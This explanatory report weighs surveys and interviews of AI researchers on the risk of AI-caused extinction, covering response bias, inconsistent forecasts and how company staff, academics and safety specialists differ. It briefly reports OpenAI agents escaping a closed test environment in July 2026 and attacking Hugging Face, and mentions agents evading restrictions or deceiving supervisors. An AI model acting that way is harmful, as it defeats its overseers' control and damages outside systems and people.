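The two results on plausibility, 36% in 2022 and 64% in 2026, don't show a trend. The 2022 question was about a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, while the Cybernews question was about a "major risk" from a machine that can improve itself, which is easier to agree with. The respondents also came from different parts of the field. Researchers may well have become more worried over those four years, but the repeated AI Impacts surveys are better evidence for that.

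## How far can the survey results be trusted?

The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of a catastrophe seriously, but poor evidence about how large that risk is. Most of the people AI Impacts invited never answered, and its invitation list probably includes too few people from frontier AI companies. Those who did answer also gave some inconsistent forecasts.

### What a low response rate allows

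AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey, and 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or a similar loss of human power. Portfolio reports that 51% of them, or about 759 people, gave at least a 10% chance. Nobody knows what the other 18,385 think, so the share among everyone invited could be almost anything:

| If the people who didn't answer were... | Share of all invited people giving at least 10% |
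|---|---|
| All below 10% | 4% |
| Half as likely to give at least 10% | 27% |
| Just like those who answered | 51% |
| All at 10% or above | 96% |

In the second row, 25.5% of the people who didn't answer would give at least 10%:

(759 + 0.255 × 18,385) / 19,874 ≈ 27%

These figures are only illustrations, because some invitations went to the wrong people. AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) for this reason. If 23% of all invitations went to the wrong people, only about 15,300 of those invited belonged in the survey, and the lowest possible figure would be 5% instead of 4%.

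Neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to work out how much keener to answer the worried researchers would have to be. Suppose that a share *p* of all researchers would give at least 10%, and that they are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. Then:

*k* × *p* / (*k* × *p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.51

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, their true share would be 34%. For it to be only 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely. A twofold difference is easy to imagine, since people like to answer surveys on subjects they care about, but a ninefold one is much harder to believe, particularly if most people didn't know the survey would mention extinction.

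Low response rates are normal for large surveys. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected only about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. The latest survey's response rate is therefore typical, but that doesn't rule out bias, since other large surveys may be biased too.

### How AI Impacts tried to avoid bias

In the 2023 invitation, AI Impacts described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It wrote individually to every author it could reach instead of using a shareable link, which a group of worried researchers could have passed around. It also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered each participant about $50. The payments and reminders should attract people without strong feelings about the subject.

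The organisers' names could still have revealed the subject. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8–9% before the reminders. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

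AI Impacts also tested the 2023 results for signs of bias. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before they reached it. Even if all of them had left because they thought the risk was tiny, including them would lower a result of 50% only to 42.5%.

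About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, and even the most skipped of the ordinary questions was answered by 90% of the people who saw it. AI Impacts found that the median would still be 5% in the worst case, where the people who stopped or skipped the question were the least worried.

The organisers then looked up details of people who hadn't answered. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but women were only about 66% as likely to take part as the average person. Women also generally gave less extreme forecasts, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average person, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

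These two differences can't have changed the results much. Women were about a tenth of the people invited, so they would have been roughly 6.6% of those who answered. Even if the share giating at least 10% differed by 20 percentage points between men and women, the imbalance would move the overall result by only 0.7 points. The shortage of people who studied in Asia would make the survey understate the risk researchers see, whereas critics suspect the survey overstates it.

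The most informative test compared respondents who had thought little about the subject with respondents as a whole. AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

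This makes it very unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median, because people who have barely thought about AI safety probably didn't spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn others about AI's dangers.

But all these people had agreed to take part, so the test can't show how they differ from people who ignored the email, including researchers who think these surveys are silly. When AI Impacts gave people who declined the 2024 survey a way to explain why, only 12 did. Two of them said one reason was to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of many thousands are far too few to estimate how common these reasons are, but their answers show that some researchers stay away because of their opinions.

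The tests also come from 2023, when a larger share of the people invited took part. A small bias could more easily change the newer results, because the median only just reached 10%. It is therefore safer to say that the typical respondent sees at least a 5% chance of disaster than to say that half of all researchers see at least a 10% chance.

### Who is missing from the list

The survey can't show the views of people AI Impacts didn't invite, however many invitees respond. AI Impacts drew its latest invitation list from papers published in 2023, so the list would leave out an engineer who spent that year training a model at OpenAI and published nothing, as well as anyone whose first paper came out in 2024.

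As frontier AI companies publish less, the list omits more of their staff. The employees it does include tend to be those whose work the companies are willing to publish. For example, it may include a researcher who studies how models behave but not a colleague who makes training cheaper.

Having too few respondents from frontier companies may barely change the overall result, but it greatly limits what the survey can show about those companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that their staff are 10% of the field but only 2% of respondents, and that 70% of them give at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 50% of other researchers. The survey would find that 50.4% of all researchers give at least that chance, when the true figure was 52%. But 2% of 1,489 respondents is only about 30 people. If 70% of those 30 gave at least a 10% chance, the true figure for the companies' staff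 could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 86%.

Other expert surveys also include few people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 272 experts in the University of Queensland and MIT study, which used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group answered. Of those who named their type of employer, 4% (nine people) worked at a frontier AI company and 45% at universities. Almost all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. This gives them relevant knowledge but also makes them an unusual group, since people who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers.

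Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts' list leaves out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on ethics and AI that she regards as leading venues in their field. People who publish there often study present harms such as discrimination, so including them could change the results on which risks deserve concern.

Grace's team answered earlier complaints that the survey wasn't representative by pointing to the people and venues it had added in 2023. Adding them hardly affected the answers on extinction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the new venues also publish mostly technical work, so this doesn't show what ethics researchers would have said.

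Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that those who answer are more junior, get less email, or are especially keen to have their views heard. AI Impacts uses the payments and reminders to address this problem, though $50 probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at a technology company.

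### Are the answers considered forecasts?

The test of people who had barely thought about advanced AI suggests that enthusiasts didn't create the survey's result, but it also means that many of the answers come from people with little basis for them.

Dietterich, the former AAAI president who declined to take part, doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit, which a 15-minute survey can't do. Grace largely agrees, and thinks more dedicated research would often be a better response to the answers than acting on the exact numbers. But where governments have to guess, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

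Dietterich also objects that some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The objection is fair for the question with five long-run outcomes, since a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible still has to imagine it. It doesn't apply to the more direct question about extinction, which refers only to "future AI advances", so a researcher who thinks AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity can answer zero.

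Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He considers this dangerous because it distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She doesn't think the different worries compete, because they all "add together as an emphasis to be careful".

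Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but more detailed questions wouldn't necessarily produce lower numbers, since the version that named loss of control as the cause had the highest median. The survey can't settle his separate claim about attention.

Some critics also distrust the survey's backers. AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has become very concerned about AI. Grace says this criticism is hard to prevent, but that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The funding is a better reason to examine the choice of questions than to suspect that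 someone altered the answers.

People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in *X*". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

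If most researchers thought that way, the survey results would be close to meaningless. Grace gives several reasons to doubt it. A person who thinks the risk is one in 20 million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1% instead of 5%. Many people also gave much higher answers, and someone who wrote 50% is unlikely to have meant a tiny fraction of 1%. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect.

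She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't. This counts against the idea that the estimates would fall sharply if people thought harder, although the researchers who were most worried to begin with may have chosen to think about it more. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the difference between 1% and 0.001%, but a weaker reason to dismiss an answer of 10%.

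### Forecasts that contradict each other

The clearest sign that the answers are not carefully worked out comes from the questions on when AI will match human workers. AI Impacts asks some researchers about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The dates below are when researchers, taken together, thought each had a 50% chance of having happened:

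| Survey | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers expect machines to be able to do every task more than half a century before they can do every occupation. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If anything, they should be able to do every occupation first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

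Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires machines to be deployed in the economy as well as able to do the work, which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts asks when machines could do the work, whether or not employers use them. Perhaps people think of a list of technical problems when they read "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Portfolio reports that the organisers still can't fully explain the gap, though they think the different definitions and wordings may account for part of it.

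The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some people how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is by a given year, and asks others in what year it will reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Researchers could misjudge the dates and still be right about the danger. But if a change of wording can move their date forecasts by 56 years, their estimates of extinction risk are probably not precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

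The organisers' choices also affect the published dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data from the earlier surveys. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he improved the original analysis in several ways and released his code, so anyone can make different choices and see how the results change.

One such choice is how to combine different people's forecasts. Suppose that three researchers see an even chance of HLMI by 2030, by 2045 and by 2300. The median date is 2045. But suppose the chances they give for HLMI by 2045 are 80%, 50% and 2%. The average chance is then:

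(80 + 50 + 2) / 3 = 44%

With this method, the group's forecast reaches a 50% chance later than 2045, though no individual forecast has changed. Both methods are reasonable, and a reader who sees only the final date can't tell which one produced it. Better analysis can make these choices visible, but it can't recover the views of people who never answered or clarify the meaning of "every occupation" for those who did.

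### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts that can now be marked right or wrong, to judge how well calibrated it is. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, which can only be checked over many predictions. Experts' past forecasts are therefore a weak guide to how far their present ones can be trusted.

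The AI Impacts surveys show researchers moving their forecasts earlier. In 2016, they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061. By 2024, they had moved that date to 2042. If the later forecast is better, the earlier one was about 19 years too late, but nobody will know whether 2042 is right until much closer to the time.

Short-term forecasts are easier to score. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement, so progress that those forecasters had expected to take a year took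 a few weeks.

This is one test, and the participants were not a sample of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey helps track a view of the future like the one in AI 2027, in which automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities. The survey probably attracted people who already took fast progress seriously, which makes their underestimate more striking.

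The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a larger effort called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It repeatedly questions the same experts and compares their answers with those of other groups. In 2026 Portfolio reported that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, for example, while the public's median was 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did.

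The experts' forecasts fall between those of the public and the company leaders. If the leaders are right, the experts will have been too cautious again. The leaders know more about unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress. Nobody can check a forecast about 2030 yet.

Forecasts are also easy to misreport. The institute asked its LEAP panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who is sure that progress won't be rapid could still give that answer if she expects 23% of her colleagues to say it was. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute at first presented results like this as ordinary probabilities, and corrected its report after critics objected.

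### Why skill at predicting progress may not carry over

A person can predict test scores well by following a trend. Predicting extinction also requires judging whether people will keep control of very capable systems, what those systems would do if they escaped control, and whether governments would act in time. There are no similar past events to learn from.

It isn't clear which way an error in researchers' forecasts of AI progress would change their estimates of the risk. If AI improves faster than they expected, people will have less time to make it safe, which suggests that the danger is higher than they thought. But a researcher who already assumed that very capable AI would arrive eventually may see no reason to change her estimate when it arrives sooner.

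Experience is also a very slow way to find out who is right. Suppose that one researcher puts the yearly chance of extinction at 0.1%, which comes to about 10% over a century, and another puts it at 0.01%. An observer who begins by thinking the two are equally likely to be right waits ten years, and nothing happens. The odds on the more worried researcher are now:

(0.999 / 0.9999)^10 ≈ 0.991

After ten safe years, the observer should still think there is a 49.8% chance that the more worried researcher is right. Those years would barely help the observer decide which of the two to believe, though they would be long enough to score hundreds of forecasts about ordinary progress.

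### Answers from December 2024

Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in 2024, almost two years ago, and some of them would probably answer differently now because of events since then. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

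Researchers' opinions can change quickly when they see something new. In the AI Digest survey, which overlapped with the latest AI Impacts survey, people who answered after the o3 announcement gave much higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those who answered before it.

Views on extinction seem to change more slowly than forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. After ChatGPT's release, for example, the forecast date for HLMI changed a lot, but the median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. The 2042 date is therefore more likely to be out of date by late 2026 than the finding that researchers see a substantial risk and disagree about its size.

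Newer polls are too small to replace the survey, but one suggests that support for slowing AI may have grown. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, Alliancy reports, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Together they make up more than half, compared with the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024. The rise may be real, but Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general.

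Expectations about timing may have moved further. Playtech reports that 66% of the same researchers thought AGI already existed or was no more than five years away: 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. This doesn't contradict a date of 2042 for HLMI, because Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI.

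At least the disagreement about risk has persisted. In late 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

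## Are researchers who work on general-purpose AI more worried than others?

Researchers who build general-purpose AI systems may be more worried than those who do applied work, but no published survey appears to compare the two groups. The nearest comparison, between university and industry researchers, shows no difference in their typical estimate of the risk. Interviews suggest that staff at frontier AI companies take the more dramatic scenarios more seriously than academics do. The clearest gap is between people who specialise in AI safety, who are more worried, and everyone else.

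### Universities and industry

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, university and industry researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, and 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an "extremely good" outcome, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10%. Estimates differed more by where researchers had studied than by where they worked, with a median of 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe.

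The median for industry researchers is weak evidence of what people who build general-purpose AI think, because "industry" covers a bank's fraud team as well as OpenAI. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 industry researchers train frontier models and put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, while 60 of the others say 5% and 30 say 1%. The industry median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the ten frontier researchers had all said 1%.

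Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The published results also report that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but this is probably a mistake. The same results list the first group's median for that outcome as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

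The closest evidence in the University College London survey is the split by belief described earlier, in which researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. People who build general-purpose AI presumably believe in AGI more often than people who build tumour detectors, so they may worry more. That is a guess, because the split groups researchers by what they believe rather than by what they work on.

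### Does knowing more about AI safety make researchers worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for reasons why experts disagree about "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the study.

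Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
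| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry researchers seem slightly less worried than academics on the first and last statements, but the groups are small. Judging by the averages, they contain about 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry. Academics and industry researchers differ by 0.3 points on the first statement, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.7. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is too large to put down to chance, though it may reflect one fellowship more than safety researchers in general.

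Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The study's summary wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

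The difference was larger between researchers who were familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and those who were not. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, teaching researchers about AI safety would make them more concerned. But causation could also run the other way, because researchers who already fear advanced AI probably read more about it than those who dismiss the fear, and so are more likely to come across terms such as "instrumental convergence".

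The seven safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation by themselves. They were about 8% of the people in the comparison and scored 1.7 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose that they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity, and that the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) was 1.3 for familiarity. The standard deviation for the statement was 1.19. Even with no relationship at all among everyone else, the correlation would be:

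0.082 × 0.918 × (−1.7) × 2 / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.17

The two familiarity figures are guesses, but they show how a few specialists can make knowledge and worry look connected across the whole field.

The study included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is slight evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, though reading for five minutes is very different from knowing a body of research.

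A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and claim that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, since the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A survey of 111 people doesn't give much support to either argument.

The participants agreed more than this dispute suggests. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a danger can deserve attention even if people generally exaggerate it.

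### Interviews with frontier company staff

The most direct evidence about frontier companies comes from later interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. The team found 15 of the 25 through papers and conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme.

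Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which is not the same as expecting extinction. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Some worried instead about a single company or country gaining a permanent lead, or about losing their own jobs.

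The interviews suggest that views differ between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of those who expressed little concern were academics. Everyone from a frontier company described regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, which they said their employers encouraged. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

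There were exceptions on both sides. One frontier researcher expected gradual change that people would see coming, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Field and colleagues didn't compare builders of general-purpose AI with applied researchers. They chose many of the academics for their work on self-improving AI or related subjects, which is very different from applied work such as forecasting electricity demand. The most relevant remark came from a professor from China, who described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in AI taking over the world. The professor also said that people in China mostly dismiss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI in an accelerating cycle. This fits the idea that people doing applied work worry less, but it is one person's impression of a very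 large country.

### People who specialise in the risks

The highest estimates come from people whose job is to reduce the danger. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, answered a survey and allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, compared with 10% and 18% in the latest AI Impacts survey. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's answer in 2023.

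The two questions aren't quite comparable, because the summit's question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count. Like AI Impacts' question, it combined extinction with disempowerment, which some attendees saw as very different. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10%, and another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

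The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided these risks deserve their full attention. Critics in the same community say the invitations also favoured a particular circle within it. The survey still shows how much specialists disagree, since a quarter answered 14% or less and a quarter answered 50% or more.

They were very concerned, but they did not want more spending on every danger from AI. While 73% wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, on average they leaned slightly towards moving resources away from the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.

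The study of 272 experts by the University of Queensland and MIT also relied on specialists, recruited through a database of experts, recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe only from those they knew about. The 10% figure reported earlier therefore applies to individual kinds of risk, not to AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports an average estimate of at least 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming no new safeguards. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

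Asking people only about their own specialities makes sense, since an expert on cyberattacks may know nothing about unemployment. But the researchers acknowledge that it may also raise the estimates, because people tend to think their own subject is especially important. The study's definition of a catastrophe also falls far short of extinction, so these estimates aren't directly comparable to the summit's 25%.

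The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, compared experts in various risks with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That seems to be the experts' typical answer, and the superforecasters' was much lower. In one analysis that combined both groups and left out people who answered zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

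There are reasons to trust and to doubt both groups. Superforecasters have a record of putting sensible numbers on uncertain events, and they have less reason than the experts to think that AI safety is important. But they built that record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as elections, and it may not help much with a technology that doesn't exist yet. The experts know more about AI, but many of them chose their careers because they were worried about it. The gap between the two groups' estimates is a good reason to doubt that knowledge of AI alone explains why the experts' are high.

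### What company staff say in public

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems they can't fully control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he had worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Coxon had therefore helped to build general-purpose AI, not just studied its dangers.

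He also said of his colleagues, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". But he gave no figures, and "could" covers anything from a 1% to a 99% chance, so the claim doesn't establish whether most of them are more worried than other researchers.

Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. A summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. The article itself names only Hubinger as giving that number.

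Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him, NDTV reports.

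Open letters involve many more people but reveal less about what each person thinks. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. But because it contains no probability, date or policy, someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%.

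These statements show that some people who build frontier AI, or run the companies that do, take the risk of extinction seriously. They don't show how many do, because nobody counts the people who agree but stay silent or who disagree and ignore the letter. If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers signed a warning, for example, those 100 might be the only ones worried, or 800 might be worried and only one in eight willing to say so publicly.

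Interviews have the same problem if the interviewer looks for people with something to say about the subject. But interviews are better for learning why people hold a view, since the interviewer can ask what would change their minds, as Field and colleagues did.

### Pay, careers and self-selection

Someone whose salary and shares depend on a company's success has a reason to play down the danger of its products, both to outsiders and to themselves. But talking about danger can also help the company, because saying a model might end the world makes the model seem extremely powerful and the work on it important. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks doomsday arguments appeal to frontier companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

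Career pressure could affect academics too. One researcher told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another had the impression that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. At frontier companies, managers encourage such conversations, so it may be more awkward there to call them ridiculous. Part of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from what people feel able to say, even to an interviewer who promises anonymity.

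The people who join frontier companies were also different before they arrived. Some of the company researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. This alone could produce a large gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of AI researchers think AGI is near, and half of them are worried about a catastrophe. Of the other 70%, only a tenth are worried. The worried share of the whole field is:

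0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%

If 80% of a company's researchers think AGI is near, its worried share is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

The company's staff would be nearly twice as worried as the field, even though working there had changed nobody's mind. If half of the worried staff then resigned, as Coxon did, 21 of every 100 researchers would leave, and 21 of the remaining 79, or about 27%, would be worried. A survey taken after the resignations would show much less worry among the staff, even if the company's work had become no safer.

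Working at an AI company may also change researchers' minds. A former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that staff there have watched AI improve at first hand and seen earlier arguments for its limits turn out to be false. That makes it reasonable to expect fast progress, but whether to expect disaster depends on how well people can control the result, which watching a model get better at programming doesn't show. Separating the effect of experience from the effect of recruitment would require questioning the same researchers before they joined a company and again a few years later.

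### Researchers who reject the extinction argument

Not everyone who has worked closely with frontier AI fears it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction aren't scientific because they can't be disproved. Coxon has partly conceded the problem, writing that it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

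Khlaaf's objection is strong against precise-looking numbers given without reasoning, but weaker against the broader worry, parts of which can be tested. For example, researchers can check whether AI agents evade restrictions or deceive the people supervising them. People can also expect harm without knowing the details. A bank's security chief may be confident that skilled hackers will get in if nobody fixes the software, without knowing which flaw they will use. The comparison is imperfect because banks have been hacked many times, while no AI has ever caused an extinction.

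Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects to one of the most common scenarios, in which AI creates a deadly virus. He told Scripps News that making one depends on the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that a single error can ruin it. If a good design were enough, he argues, developing drugs would be very easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that many people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to do, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing the virus.

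Larsen explains how an AI might trick a person into doing the physical work, but this doesn't remove the difficulty Xing describes. That person would still have to make the virus work, probably after many failed attempts, and other people might notice. But Xing is describing how hard the task is with today's knowledge, while the people he disagrees with worry about systems that know far more. His argument is therefore stronger against predictions of extinction within a few years than against predictions of extinction at any time.

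Others doubt that AI will ever have goals of its own. One expert who answered Field's survey wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives. Another thought that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI, and a third thought the real danger is slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A fourth objected to forecasts that simply extend a trend, because the same method would predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

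The point about motivation is less reassuring than it was when people mainly used language models to answer questions, because companies now build agents that pursue a goal over many steps. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, regardless of whether they had real motives.
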